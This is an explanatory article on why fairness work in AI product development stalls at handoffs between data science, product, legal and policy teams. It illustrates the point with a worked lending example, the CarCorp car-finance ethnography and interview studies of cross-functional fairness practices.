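# Organisational barriers to fairness work across teams in AI product development

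## Fairness work and the teams it passes through

Fairness work means finding, measuring and reducing the ways a system treats some groups of people worse than others. In companies that build products with artificial intelligence (AI), no single team does all of it. Data scientists can measure a disparity, but a product manager usually decides whether to delay the launch while they reduce it, a lawyer advises whether the remedy is legal, and policy staff decide what the company tells regulators and the public. Managers call this joint work cross-functional collaboration. A good deal of fairness work stalls at handoffs, the points where a task, result or decision passes from one team to another. Since about 2019, researchers have documented why, mostly by interviewing the people who do the work.

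### One lending model, four teams

A hypothetical lender wants software to decide on personal loans. A product manager starts with the business aim of approving more loans, faster, without losing more money on bad ones. Product managers there earn bonuses for loan volume and launching on time. The product manager gives the data scientists a short brief with a deadline.

The brief doesn't specify what the software should predict, so the data scientists choose the chance that a borrower misses three payments in the first year. Turning a business aim into a quantity that a model can predict is called problem formulation. The data scientists' choice already affects fairness, because a seasonal worker who misses three winter payments and repays everything by August counts as a bad borrower. The data scientists get credit for accuracy on past loans, and they hand over a score, a cut-off for approval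 and a test report with an average error rate.

The report goes to the legal team. Lawyers know which inputs the lender may not use and what a court might treat as discrimination. In the United States, they may also ask about a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. People are more likely to notice a lawsuit than one that a lawyer prevented, which gives lawyers a reason to be cautious. The legal team returns a clearance, often with conditions.

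Policy staff wrote the lender's public promise to treat every applicant fairly before anyone had picked a model, and they will have to defend it if a journalist or regulator asks. The company judges them on its reputation. They hand on the promise and some internal rules, but the promise contains no number, so somebody else has to decide what would count as keeping it.

All four teams can do their jobs well and still ship an unfair product, because nobody is promoted for reducing a disparity. Real companies have a similar problem. In a policy brief on ethics work at technology companies, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described ethics as hard to quantify and "easy to de-prioritize" where metrics drive a company's goals. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because ethics staff lost the relationships and institutional knowledge their work depended on.

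### What the data scientists can measure

Suppose the data scientists test the model on 1,000 past applicants and it gets 60 of them wrong, an error rate of 6%. Disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for each group, not just on average. In this case, the model makes 32 errors among the 800 applicants in group A (4%) and 28 among the 200 in group B (14%). The larger group dominates the average (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%), so a report with only the overall figure would hide group B's higher error rate.

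An error can also mean either turning down someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who would not. The full test results separate the two.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Approved | 480 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| Would repay | 480 | 100 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 464 (96.7%) | 81 (81%) |
| Would not repay | 320 | 100 |
| Approved, of those who would not repay | 16 (5%) | 9 (9%) |

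Demographic parity means that groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, compared with 1 at parity. The calculation does not include whether applicants would repay.

Equalized odds requires the true-positive rate (here, the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves) and the false-positive rate (the share of bad borrowers whom it approves) to be the same across groups. The invented model fails both requirements. Its true-positive rates are 96.7% for group A and 81% for group B, and its false-positive rates are 5% and 9%. The lender therefore turns away about 3% of group A's good borrowers and 19% of group B's.

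A lender generally can't equalize both error rates and approval rates across groups that repay at different rates. A group's approval rate equals TPR × *r* + FPR × (1 − *r*), where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates and *r* is the share of the group who would repay. That share is 60% in group A and 50% in group B. If both groups had the same TPR and FPR, a condition called equalized odds, their approval rates would still differ by (TPR − FPR) × (0.60 − 0.50). The difference is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model can't tell borrowers who would repay from those who wouldn't. Even a perfect model, which satisfies equalized odds, would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of about 0.83. The lender therefore has to choose which condition to prioritize, or how far to compromise, and a data scientist has no special authority to make that choice.

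Real lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so they would have to estimate some of the table. They also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, but practitioners in finance work under limits on collecting and using demographic data. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found this in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of responsible AI, the umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

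### The fairness gap, and an objection to it

The lender promises to treat every applicant fairly, but it approves group B at three-quarters of the rate of group A and refuses far more of group B's good borrowers. The fairness gap is the difference between what an organisation says about fairness and what its products do.

The gap between ethics policies and practice is older than AI. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, recounts a 1990s study of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but they varied widely in how far they put them into practice. AI companies and governments later began issuing principles too. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of AI ethics by 2019. Many of the principles resembled those of medical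 ethics, and Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well outside medicine. Doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, and have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers had none of these to a comparable degree.

More recent evidence from outside the companies is consistent with this. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson compared the websites and technical documents behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with the chatbots' behaviour. The announcement of their study, George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), describes a "striking disconnect" between what the firms say about responsible AI and what they do. Such comparisons can show that a gap exists, but not in which team or meeting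 it arose.

Some researchers think it is wrong to picture a gap between principles and practices. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, challenged the common metaphor of toolkits and guidelines as a bridge between the two. The metaphor assumes that principles and practices are separate, that work runs in a line from one to the other, and that neither changes along the way. Ruster and Davis then did fieldwork in three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were actively reworking their principles and practices. They found the two mixed together, with no straight line between them and with values that changed over time and circumstance. Herzog and Blank argue in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* that calls to bridge the gap with clear rules or hired ethics experts tend to turn ethics into another technical implementation job when the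 motive is faster adoption or more trust.

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in police, commercial, research and survivor-support settings. Almost everyone in that field cares about the cause, so indifference is a poor explanation for what goes wrong. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account, somebody has to see a concern as an ethical problem, judge it important, find room to act on it, and get it built into the system or its rules. The concern can shrink or disappear at any of these points. Many of the decisions that matter also don't look like ethical decisions. For example, developers have treated certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. That looks like a question about data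 quality, much like the lender's question about missed payments.

The fairness gap mostly survives the objection as a measurement, since the ratio is 0.75 whichever metaphor one uses. Three startups are also a thin basis for generalising to large companies. In a small firm, the person who writes the principle may sit next to the person who writes the code, whereas a lender with four departments has them working separately. But the objection seriously weakens the gap as an explanation. The lender's policy staff had not finished their principle, so the problem was not simply that the engineers failed to carry it out. "Fairly" could mean demographic parity or equalized odds, and nobody could have settled which without seeing the test results and arguing about them.

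### Why handoffs fail

Organisation researchers studied this kind of problem decades before fairness in AI became a concern. In *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, Dougherty (1992) asked why innovators in big companies struggle to link technical possibilities with market needs. Part of the reason was that departments live in different "thought worlds", shared ways of understanding a product that keep specialists from combining what they know. The lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process* list Dougherty's four thought worlds as technical, field, manufacturing and planning. In Dougherty's account, company routines for defining markets, setting product standards and managing relations between departments made it even harder for departments to learn from each other. At the invented lender, each specialist has a correct but different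 view of the same product. The data scientists see a classifier that is wrong 6% of the time, the lawyers see a decision that somebody may contest, and the product manager sees an approval that takes two minutes instead of two days.

Better mutual understanding would solve only part of the problem. In *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations*, Dougherty and Hardy (1996) examined 15 firms with an average of 54,000 employees. New products were not connected to the firms' resources, processes and strategy, and the innovators lacked the power to make those connections.

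Paul Carlile, a management scholar, combined interpretation and power in one scheme, which began with an ethnography of four departments that depended on one another to make a high-volume product. *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002) describes the departments' knowledge as "localized, embedded, and invested", meaning that people's knowledge is about their own problems, is part of their working habits, and is something they have a stake in. Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) then distinguishes three kinds of boundary between departments, each harder to cross than the one before.

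Once people at a syntactic boundary share a vocabulary, they only have to *transfer* knowledge. A technical specification or a price is enough for this as long as conditions stay stable. A semantic boundary appears when something new comes along and the old words no longer mean the same to everyone, so people have to *translate*. Carlile's example in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004) is what "price" now means. At a pragmatic boundary, the parties' interests also conflict, so they have to negotiate trade-offs and *transform* what they know and how they work, which takes effort. Each boundary adds to the requirements of the one before, so people negotiating over interests still need shared words and meanings.

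Deng and colleagues don't use Carlile's scheme, but their review contains a fairness example for each boundary.

- **Vocabulary.** Across interview studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact, which compares rates of favourable outcomes, and equal opportunity, which compares true-positive rates. Data scientists and engineers also often lacked training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to designers, business managers and compliance staff.
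- **Meaning.** In a 2022 study, participants tried to reduce bias by deleting or ignoring a person's sex in the data. For them a fair model was one that could not see sex. Under either definition in the lending example, a fair model is one whose results meet a condition across groups, and nobody can check that without knowing the groups. Two colleagues could agree to "make it fair" and set off in opposite directions.
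- **Interest.** Fairness staff often work to timelines and budgets that product or model teams set. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that the time they got allowed only a surface-level check for bias. When the work would cost money or delay a launch, those who argued for it frequently met resistance from leadership.

Carlile warns against mismatches, above all treating a conflict of interests as a matter of passing on information. In the example given, General Electric began selling jet engines at cost in the early 1990s and making its money on servicing them. That only worked if the engines were easy to service, so the company gave maintenance workers a say in design, which meant changing who sat on product teams and who could question whom. Its rival Pratt and Whitney bought service companies but left its products and organisation largely as they were, and it mostly lost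 money when it serviced its own engines. This is a single case interpreted through the framework it is meant to illustrate, so it doesn't test that framework. Still, the same mismatch can arise in fairness work. If a data scientist at the lender emails the table of results to a product manager with a launch on Friday, the email passes on the information but doesn't resolve the conflict of interests, so the launch will probably go ahead.

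Boundary objects have become a popular device for working across boundaries in fairness work. Star and Griesemer (1989) described them in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939, where amateur collectors, professional biologists and administrators had to cooperate without sharing the same goals. Specimens, field notes and maps helped them do it. A birdwatcher and a biologist could both recognise and use a dead bird, even though it meant different things to them. Such objects are adaptable enough for each group's purposes and robust enough to stay the same thing for all of them. Star and Griesemer distinguished four types: repositories, ideal types, coincident boundaries and standardised forms.

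The lender's table of results could be a boundary object. A data scientist reads it as a list of things to debug, a lawyer as possible evidence, and a product manager as a risk to the launch date. Deng and colleagues ask researchers to design more boundary objects, in the form of reports, templates and charts. Having several audiences is not enough to make a chart a boundary object. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that most people who used the idea had adopted only the point that groups can interpret an object differently. They neglected the working arrangements around the object and the movement between a loose common version and each group's more precise one. At the museum, for example, collectors followed strict, simple rules for labelling what they brought in. A fairness report produced without an agreed method, and without agreed time in anyone's week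 to work on it, lacks most of what made the museum's bird specimens useful to different groups.

Some employees do bridging work, translating and aligning ideas about fairness between roles, usually outside their job description. Some resort to piggybacking, attaching fairness work to a process that is already compulsory, such as a privacy review.

### How researchers know

The best overview of the evidence is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. They searched for peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2018 and August 2025, and read all 161 qualifying studies without using generative AI. All nine reviewers had written studies of this kind themselves, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it. The review covers responsible AI in general, and fairness is a large part of it.

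Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. The literature therefore offers much better evidence of what practitioners regard as obstacles than of whether removing an obstacle changes a product.

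The literature is also mostly Western. The review counts 130 papers with participants from the United States, 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine with participants from Asia. The American figure is uncertain, because the review elsewhere gives the share of studies that recruited in the United States as 38%, which is inconsistent with 130 of 161. Researchers who looked beyond the West found differences. In a 2023 comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more likely to expect it to narrow income gaps between regions.

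Within those limits, Deng and colleagues found progress. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had tested one often did so after a public incident or because one colleague kept pushing for it. Some found biases "by happenstance". From 2023 onwards, more practitioners described established procedures, specialist roles and toolkits in regular use, and some teams had begun to consider fairness as early as problem formulation. Much of this evidence comes from comparing different samples from different years, which is a weak way to measure change. Stronger evidence comes from a study whose author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they reported that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously.

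Companies can take fairness seriously without funding the work. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest studies to those of 2025, mention that companies often put responsible AI work behind other AI development. Teams are short of staff, companies assign engineers to the core model first, and startups have even less spare capacity than large firms. Regulation does not reliably solve this. Studies in finance, human resources and healthcare found companies that had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it.

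The figure of 120 is the number of papers that raise the point, so it doesn't measure the share of companies where it holds. Many of the people interviewed also do responsible AI work themselves and would naturally like more resources for it. The point is still hard to dismiss, because it recurs across so many firms, roles and years. A more awkward limitation for anyone interested in handoffs is that the researchers concentrated on machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers. Deng and colleagues name product managers, lawyers, policy staff and executives among those who need more study. At the invented lender, those are the people who would receive the table of results and decide what to do about it.

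## A car-finance project and the choice of what to predict

Real teams often choose what to predict in stages, with several people changing the target along the way, whereas the data scientists at the invented lender chose it on their own in one step. The most detailed account of this process is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an ethnography, which is a study in which the researcher spends months among the people being studied. It followed a project meant to find car buyers who could get a loan despite bad credit.

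One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, from June to November 2017. Its core team of eight to eleven data scientists served the company's many subsidiaries. The researcher led two other projects there, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. The account therefore draws on meetings observed as they happened as well as on interviews.

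### From a good lead to a credit score

One subsidiary, CarCorp, sold leads to car dealers. Each lead was a record of somebody who wanted to buy a car on credit, with details such as their address, mortgage and job. These people had little credit history or low credit scores, between 300 and 600 on a scale that runs to 850.

Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Business staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the business staff and data scientists decided to match people to dealers, using a model to predict which dealer was most likely to lend to each person.

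This already raised a fairness question, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would learn their preferences, including any prejudices. But Brian wanted to keep the dealers happy, and giving them more of what they had chosen before was a good way to do that. Nobody Passi and Barocas describe in these discussions had the job of speaking for the borrowers.

The data scientists then looked at the records and reported that they couldn't do the matching. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told the company which ones they had approved, and dealers had little reason to. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, and meanwhile both teams looked for something else to predict. Without those decisions, CarCorp also couldn't check whether dealers turned down some groups more than others. In Passi and Barocas's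 account, people discussed the missing data only as an obstacle to prediction.

Credit scores looked like a substitute. Ron, a business analyst, pointed out that two people with the same age, income and housing payment could have very different scores, and a dealer might finance only one of them. CarCorp had scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads. The Fair Credit Reporting Act barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it relied on approximate score ranges that came with some leads. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for everyone else.

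Predicting a score that the law won't let you look up without permission is a little odd, and a lawyer might have said so. Someone might also have asked whether the tenth with known scores resembled the rest. The scores came only from certain suppliers, so any group that reached CarCorp by other routes would be scarce in the training data. Ron did distrust the ranges: "Never realistic, but we pay money, and we have this data." But Ron was worried about data quality in general and did not ask which borrowers the errors would affect.

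The suppliers' ranges also overlapped. One supplier might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500, so Alex, the data scientist on the project, couldn't use the ranges as categories. The business analysts got around this by having Alex predict only whether each person's score was above or below 500, because market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above that number.

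By now a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of a lead. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, a proxy being something measurable that replaces what one wants to know. Adding the credit score mattered a lot to borrowers. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. The analysts had then suggested a cut-off at 500 to make Alex's job easier. With that cut-off, CarCorp might never refer people with lower scores to a dealer, even if some dealer had financed similar people before.

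This still didn't make the task easy enough. Many people had scores of 476–525, on both sides of the line, and Alex's models did slightly better than a coin flip at best. Several quotations and dates match those in *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), which almost certainly describes the same project under other pseudonyms. This section uses the 2019 names. According to the 2018 paper, Alex reached 76% by deleting everyone with a score of 476–525 from the data. Borrowers with a score of 490 would still turn up, so the test left out the people the model was most likely to get wrong.

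Alex had wanted to correct the data once before, when more than 50,000 applicants were listed as earning over $5,000 a month. Alex took this for an error, assuming that people with such salaries wouldn't need special financing. The director of data science and the chief technology officer explained that a well-paid person can have debts or a past bankruptcy. "Don't fix anything, please!" said the director. Passi and Jackson mention no similar objection to deleting the people around 500.

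The team also looked for more data. A project manager found free figures from the tax authority on incomes and house affordability by zip code. These could have acted as a proxy for race in the model, because race and neighbourhood are often linked in the United States. Alex tested the figures and found that they did not improve the model's performance. The team also considered paid data from Experian, a credit bureau, but didn't buy it because nobody could tell beforehand whether it would help. The project stopped two months later.

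Passi and Barocas report that nobody explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that business needs, cost and the available data did far more to shape the target. They don't accuse anyone of behaving badly. Each change to the target solved a practical problem for the people working on it, who had no reason to ask anyone else. Neither paper mentions a lawyer or policy specialist in these decisions, although the legal department vetted the researcher's own paperwork. Credit discrimination law gives lenders a reason to involve lawyers, but CarCorp made no lending decisions itself, so the law may have seemed less relevant.

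Timing probably mattered too. Passi and Barocas quote an observation from a white paper Barocas co-wrote in 2017 that teams make many of these decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will work. A fairness review looks like a waste of time when the model may never be built, and people rarely reconsider the choice of target afterward.

### How the target changes who gets a loan

Suppose a company like CarCorp has eight people looking for a loan, four from group A and four from group B, and can refer four of them to dealers. People in group B tend to have shorter credit histories, which lowers their credit scores, but some dealers will lend to them because they have steady jobs. One model predicts the chance that a person's score is above 500. Another predicts the chance that the best-matched dealer would finance that person. Bold marks the four highest chances in each column.

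| Applicant | Score above 500 | Dealer approves | Dealer approves, if dealers are prejudiced against group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **90%** | **85%** | **85%** |
| A2 | **80%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| A3 | **70%** | 50% | **50%** |
| A4 | 35% | 45% | **45%** |
| B1 | **75%** | **70%** | 40% |
| B2 | 45% | **65%** | 35% |
| B3 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| B4 | 20% | 30% | 0% |

With the credit-score target, the company forwards three people from group A and one from group B. With the dealer target, B2 rises from fifth place to third and A3 drops from fourth to fifth, so each group gets two places, which is demographic parity. In the last column, dealers' prejudice lowers every group B applicant's chances by 30 percentage points. A model that has learned from those dealers forwards nobody from group B, so the credit score is the fairer target, at least by this measure.

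Passi and Barocas make a similar argument about CarCorp, but without numbers. Matching gives more people a chance of a loan, whereas a score cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they would previously have turned down. They don't think either is obviously better. Which is better depends partly on how dealers had behaved, and CarCorp lacked the data to find out.

Some standard fairness tests would miss the problem, because data scientists usually test a model against the target they trained it on. A model that perfectly predicted who had a score above 500 would satisfy equalized odds for that target, but it could still select far fewer people from group B. Checking demographic parity would expose the difference, but it wouldn't show that another target could reduce it.

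The target can also be wrong more often for one group. Passi and Barocas give the example of models that use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrest records are racially biased. The test data contain the same bias as the training data, so the model's measured performance can look fine.

CarCorp's model never launched and nobody measured its results by group, so its effect on borrowers is hypothetical. Healthcare has a better-documented example. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on an algorithm that was supposed to find the sickest patients and recommend them for extra care. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs instead of sickness, which added to racial disparities in who got the care.

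### Why staff trusted one model and not another

The data scientists also had to persuade CarCorp's staff to use the model. Alex presented the 76% result in slides, and a project manager felt that the only question for the business team was "do you like these numbers?" The team didn't like them, and couldn't follow the explanation of how the model produced them. Alex had used a neural network, a type of model whose individual decisions even specialists struggle to explain, and considered such explanations "not that important". The director of data science wanted the business team to trust the model provisionally and check it in a pilot, but they didn't trust it enough to do that.

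They were right to be wary, though there were better reasons than the ones they gave. Passi and Jackson define the 76% as the share of people the model placed above 500 who really were above it. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people were above 500 to begin with, which Passi and Jackson don't report. If 76% of them were, a rule that placed everybody above 500 would do just as well. Passi and Jackson also don't report anyone on the business side objecting that people around 500 were missing, or asking whether a credit score was the right thing to predict.

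A weaker-looking model was better received at another subsidiary, where the data scientists were trying to predict which clients would cancel a subscription. Even with the better of two models, only about 30% of the flagged clients went on to cancel, and one analyst had hoped for 80% or 90%. The data scientists played down the 30% figure and presented a ranked list of clients at risk, along with the factors that most influenced the predictions. The analysts called the results useful within minutes, because the factors matched what they already believed, and they agreed to a pilot.

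One analyst asked why an expected factor was missing from the top ten. The data science team's project manager replied that the business might already be handling that factor so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. This could be true, but if people take expected results as confirmation of the model and unexpected ones as discoveries, it is hard to see what result would be evidence against the model.

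This is a bad way to catch unfairness. If analysts already believe that people from a certain neighbourhood don't repay, they will find a model that matches this belief sensible and will be more likely to question a fairness test that contradicts it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case from education in *Measurement as Bricolage*. Engineers and product managers distrusted a data scientist's measure of student engagement when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features.

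Passi and Jackson also found that DataVector's staff put much more effort into documenting code than into recording the judgments behind it, such as how to prepare the data. Somebody who took over the CarCorp model might have found the code without any explanation of why the cut-off was 500. The researchers started keeping detailed records of decisions at the company, but they don't report whether this changed anything.

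### How far one project generalises

Passi and Barocas chose CarCorp because the work of problem formulation was especially visible there. They say they saw similar dynamics in several other DataVector projects, but they don't describe them. The two papers come from the same fieldwork, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Business staff saw the researcher as a member of the data science team and were reluctant to criticise the team. Some said things like "maybe the problem is on our side", so the papers may understate the business staff's complaints.

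Data scientists also change the target to suit the data outside car finance. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare in late 2023 and found five common ways of reworking a target. They call the method CarCorp used "swapping". One participant had planned to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found this too hard and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available data.

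Participants were often stricter about predictive performance than about whether the target measured the right thing, which is harder to reduce to one number. One used a minimum score of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to decide whether a project should go ahead. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks and at least six worked in universities, so the study can't establish how common this is in companies.

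One participant, a data scientist, did stop a project. The team had built a model to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But the data scientist realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. CarCorp could have had a similar problem with the tenth of scores it knew. The data scientist spotted the flaw because of a personal interest in biostatistics, which a company can't count on.

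Guerdan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to make teams fix the target before they train a model, because people find out what their data can support only by working with it. They suggest agreeing minimum standards at the start, so that a team can change the target without gradually accepting worse ones. At CarCorp, this could have meant deciding how closely credit scores had to follow dealers' decisions, for each group of borrowers, before accepting the scores as a substitute. Guerdan and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and there is little other research on defining the problem. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that only six of 95 studies dealt with it, compared with 31 on model development and 34 on monitoring.

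### Who decides what fairness requires

The DataVector fieldwork dates from 2017. More recent interviews suggest that some teams do raise fairness early in a project, but treat it as a problem with their data. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. Their invitations didn't mention fairness, which made it less likely that only people already interested in it would reply.

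When the interviewers asked about fairness concerns early in a project, eight participants described unbalanced or badly labelled data, four described groups with too many or too few records, and one described a region with no data. None of these concerns was about what the model should predict. Better data would help many projects, but a CarCorp team with perfectly balanced data would still have had to choose whether to predict credit scores or dealers' decisions.

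Some participants did turn fairness concerns into requirements. One met with the finance department and agreed to exclude "special abilities" from the model's inputs. Another required a model to predict traffic consistently on all types of road, a sensible aim that relates at most indirectly to how a system treats groups of people.

Nine participants said technical and domain experts interpret such requirements, seven said cross-functional teams do, and four said managers do. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that practitioners make most fairness decisions with little direction from above. These counts are only weak evidence for that, because almost all the participants had technical jobs and may have just named the people they worked with. Most were in teams of four to 12, and the sample did not cover large companies with ethics boards or specialist fairness staff. The paper's tables are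 also inconsistent on some other counts. For example, one lists 12 participants with little or no fairness evaluation, and another lists eight.

The answers about priorities are harder to dismiss, since people usually want to sound responsible in an interview about fairness. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees left fairness out of their decisions when they weighed it against performance, usability and deadlines. One developer saw no trade-off because "we didn't have a requirement for fairness". A data science manager had made fairness a regular topic in planning meetings and reported results by gender, age and region, but still said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody made it an explicit product requirement. At CarCorp, Brian set the requirement by asking for leads that dealers would keep paying for.

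## How staff in seventeen companies work across roles

No one at CarCorp was responsible for raising fairness concerns. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied people who raise such concerns even when it isn't their job. Their 23 participants, from 17 companies, had all dealt with a fairness problem alongside colleagues in other roles. Six were data scientists and six worked on user experience (UX), designing how a product works for people and studying how they use it. The others were three product managers and two each of machine-learning engineers, software engineers, research scientists and subject-matter experts.

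The researchers had difficulty recruiting participants. They approached contacts at large technology companies, posted on social media and asked participants to pass the invitation on. Of the 25 people who filled in the first screening form, 17 completed an interview, which lasted about an hour. The researchers invited all 17 to a workshop, and six came. A second call drew 42 responses, but only 19 people answered the email about dates, and six could attend. The five workshops had two or three participants each. In the first two, participants discussed the early findings and worked out how they would tackle one of the obstacles. In the other three, they mapped how their companies build a product, stage by stage, and who was missing from the fairness work at each stage.

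Deng and colleagues suspect that some people dropped out because the subject was too sensitive, and it was also hard to find times that suited staff from several companies. Those who dropped out may have had worse experiences than those who stayed, or less to say. Nine of the 17 companies had at least 25,000 employees, and 15 of the 23 participants were in the United States. None of the participants had a job title in law or policy. The study is good evidence of the things motivated insiders try, mostly in big companies, but it gives only their side. For example, one research scientist described engineers walking out of discussions about fairness, but the researchers did not ask those engineers why.

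### Two ways to evaluate the same product

Technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs. A software engineer said they did this "without thinking about how [these models] interact with real customers". UX staff and product managers knew more about customers' worries, but often couldn't turn them into tests. Deng and colleagues call these two approaches model-focused and user-focused evaluation.

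Each approach can miss what the other finds. A data scientist at the invented lender would see that the model wrongly refuses 19% of group B's good borrowers and only about 3% of group A's, and would try to narrow the gap. A UX researcher who watched people apply might notice that seasonal workers give up when the form asks for their current employer. Those workers never get a decision, so they don't appear in the data scientist's table, and no change to the model would help them. But the UX researcher could watch applicants all week without finding the gap in refusal rates, because each person knows only about their own refusal.

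AI teams usually trust numbers more than interviews or observations, so the two sides don't have equal standing when they disagree. Participants said this preference made it harder to combine the two kinds of evaluation.

### Bridging work

Some participants got product staff and engineers to evaluate the product in the same room. One product manager turned some of the team's regular progress meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team did a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and the effects of each failure. They looked at what the model's false-positive and false-negative rates meant for the ways customers used the product. For every step in building the model, the product team had to supply a fairness requirement, and the engineers had to supply a specific guideline for meeting it.

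At the lender, a false negative means refusing a good borrower, who may pay a higher rate elsewhere, and a false positive leaves somebody with a debt they can't repay. Once the product manager sees the errors this way, they might require the lender to refuse no more than 5% of good borrowers in either group. The data scientists would then know to cut wrongful refusals in group B from 19% to 5%. They could also warn that a more lenient model would probably approve more people who don't repay, which would give the team a specific trade-off to debate.

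A UX practitioner ran similar sessions and sketched diagrams while colleagues talked, to show how their different evaluations were connected. The practitioner said people began to use similar terms and to collaborate because "they finally understood each other's goals", but the study has no account from the people who attended.

The same practitioner had also seen conversations about fairness make no progress because colleagues hadn't agreed on what fairness meant for their product's users. A subject-matter expert found that some coworkers didn't know AI could cause representational harms, such as stereotyping a group, demeaning it or leaving it out altogether.

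Participants tried several ways of starting conversations about fairness with colleagues in other roles. One UX designer ran a workshop like those designers often hold for clients, and asked colleagues what a fair product recommendation system would be. People new to the subject often didn't know what to say, so another practitioner brought a deck of cards with a hundred questions about ethics and values in product design. Three participants organised company-wide hackathons, often during problem formulation, because engineers already knew and liked the format. A similar event at CarCorp might have given somebody a chance to ask how a cut-off at 500 would affect borrowers.

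Some staff also wrote documents to help colleagues in other roles. Participants found published fairness guidelines too abstract, and technical staff often couldn't tell from them which metric suited their product. A data scientist in healthcare worked with UX researchers on a glossary that explained equalized odds and demographic parity through real situations in their service. A product manager annotated the company's fairness guidelines with examples and prompts, such as what a guideline meant for a sentiment analysis product. A UX practitioner listed a system's direct users and the people it might affect who never used it, then shared the list with AI teams across the organisation. Two data scientists who heard about this in a workshop thought such documents would be extremely valuable.

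In Carlile's terms, most of this helps people transfer and translate knowledge, but it does much less about conflicting interests.

### Fairness questions on a privacy form

Deng and colleagues found that participants often got around the conflict of interests by piggybacking. The researchers took the term from studies of companies' environmental work, where managers short of resources attached their projects to programmes that already had support.

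One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams work out whether an AI feature might be racially biased against its users, but the company repeatedly rejected them. Its leaders and teams did take privacy very seriously, and every product team had to complete the privacy team's ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching anything. A teammate suggested adding fairness to that form. The data scientist built an alliance with the privacy team, and questions about fairness in machine learning were added. Because the form was mandatory, nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them.

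The company apparently objected less to fairness questions than to a separate procedure for asking them. The new questions also made more people aware of fairness, and staff from other teams got in touch because they wanted to work on it too. Three other participants had used compulsory privacy procedures in a similar way. One of them, a product manager, always started with small additions to the privacy process because "we don't have to evangelize about how important privacy is".

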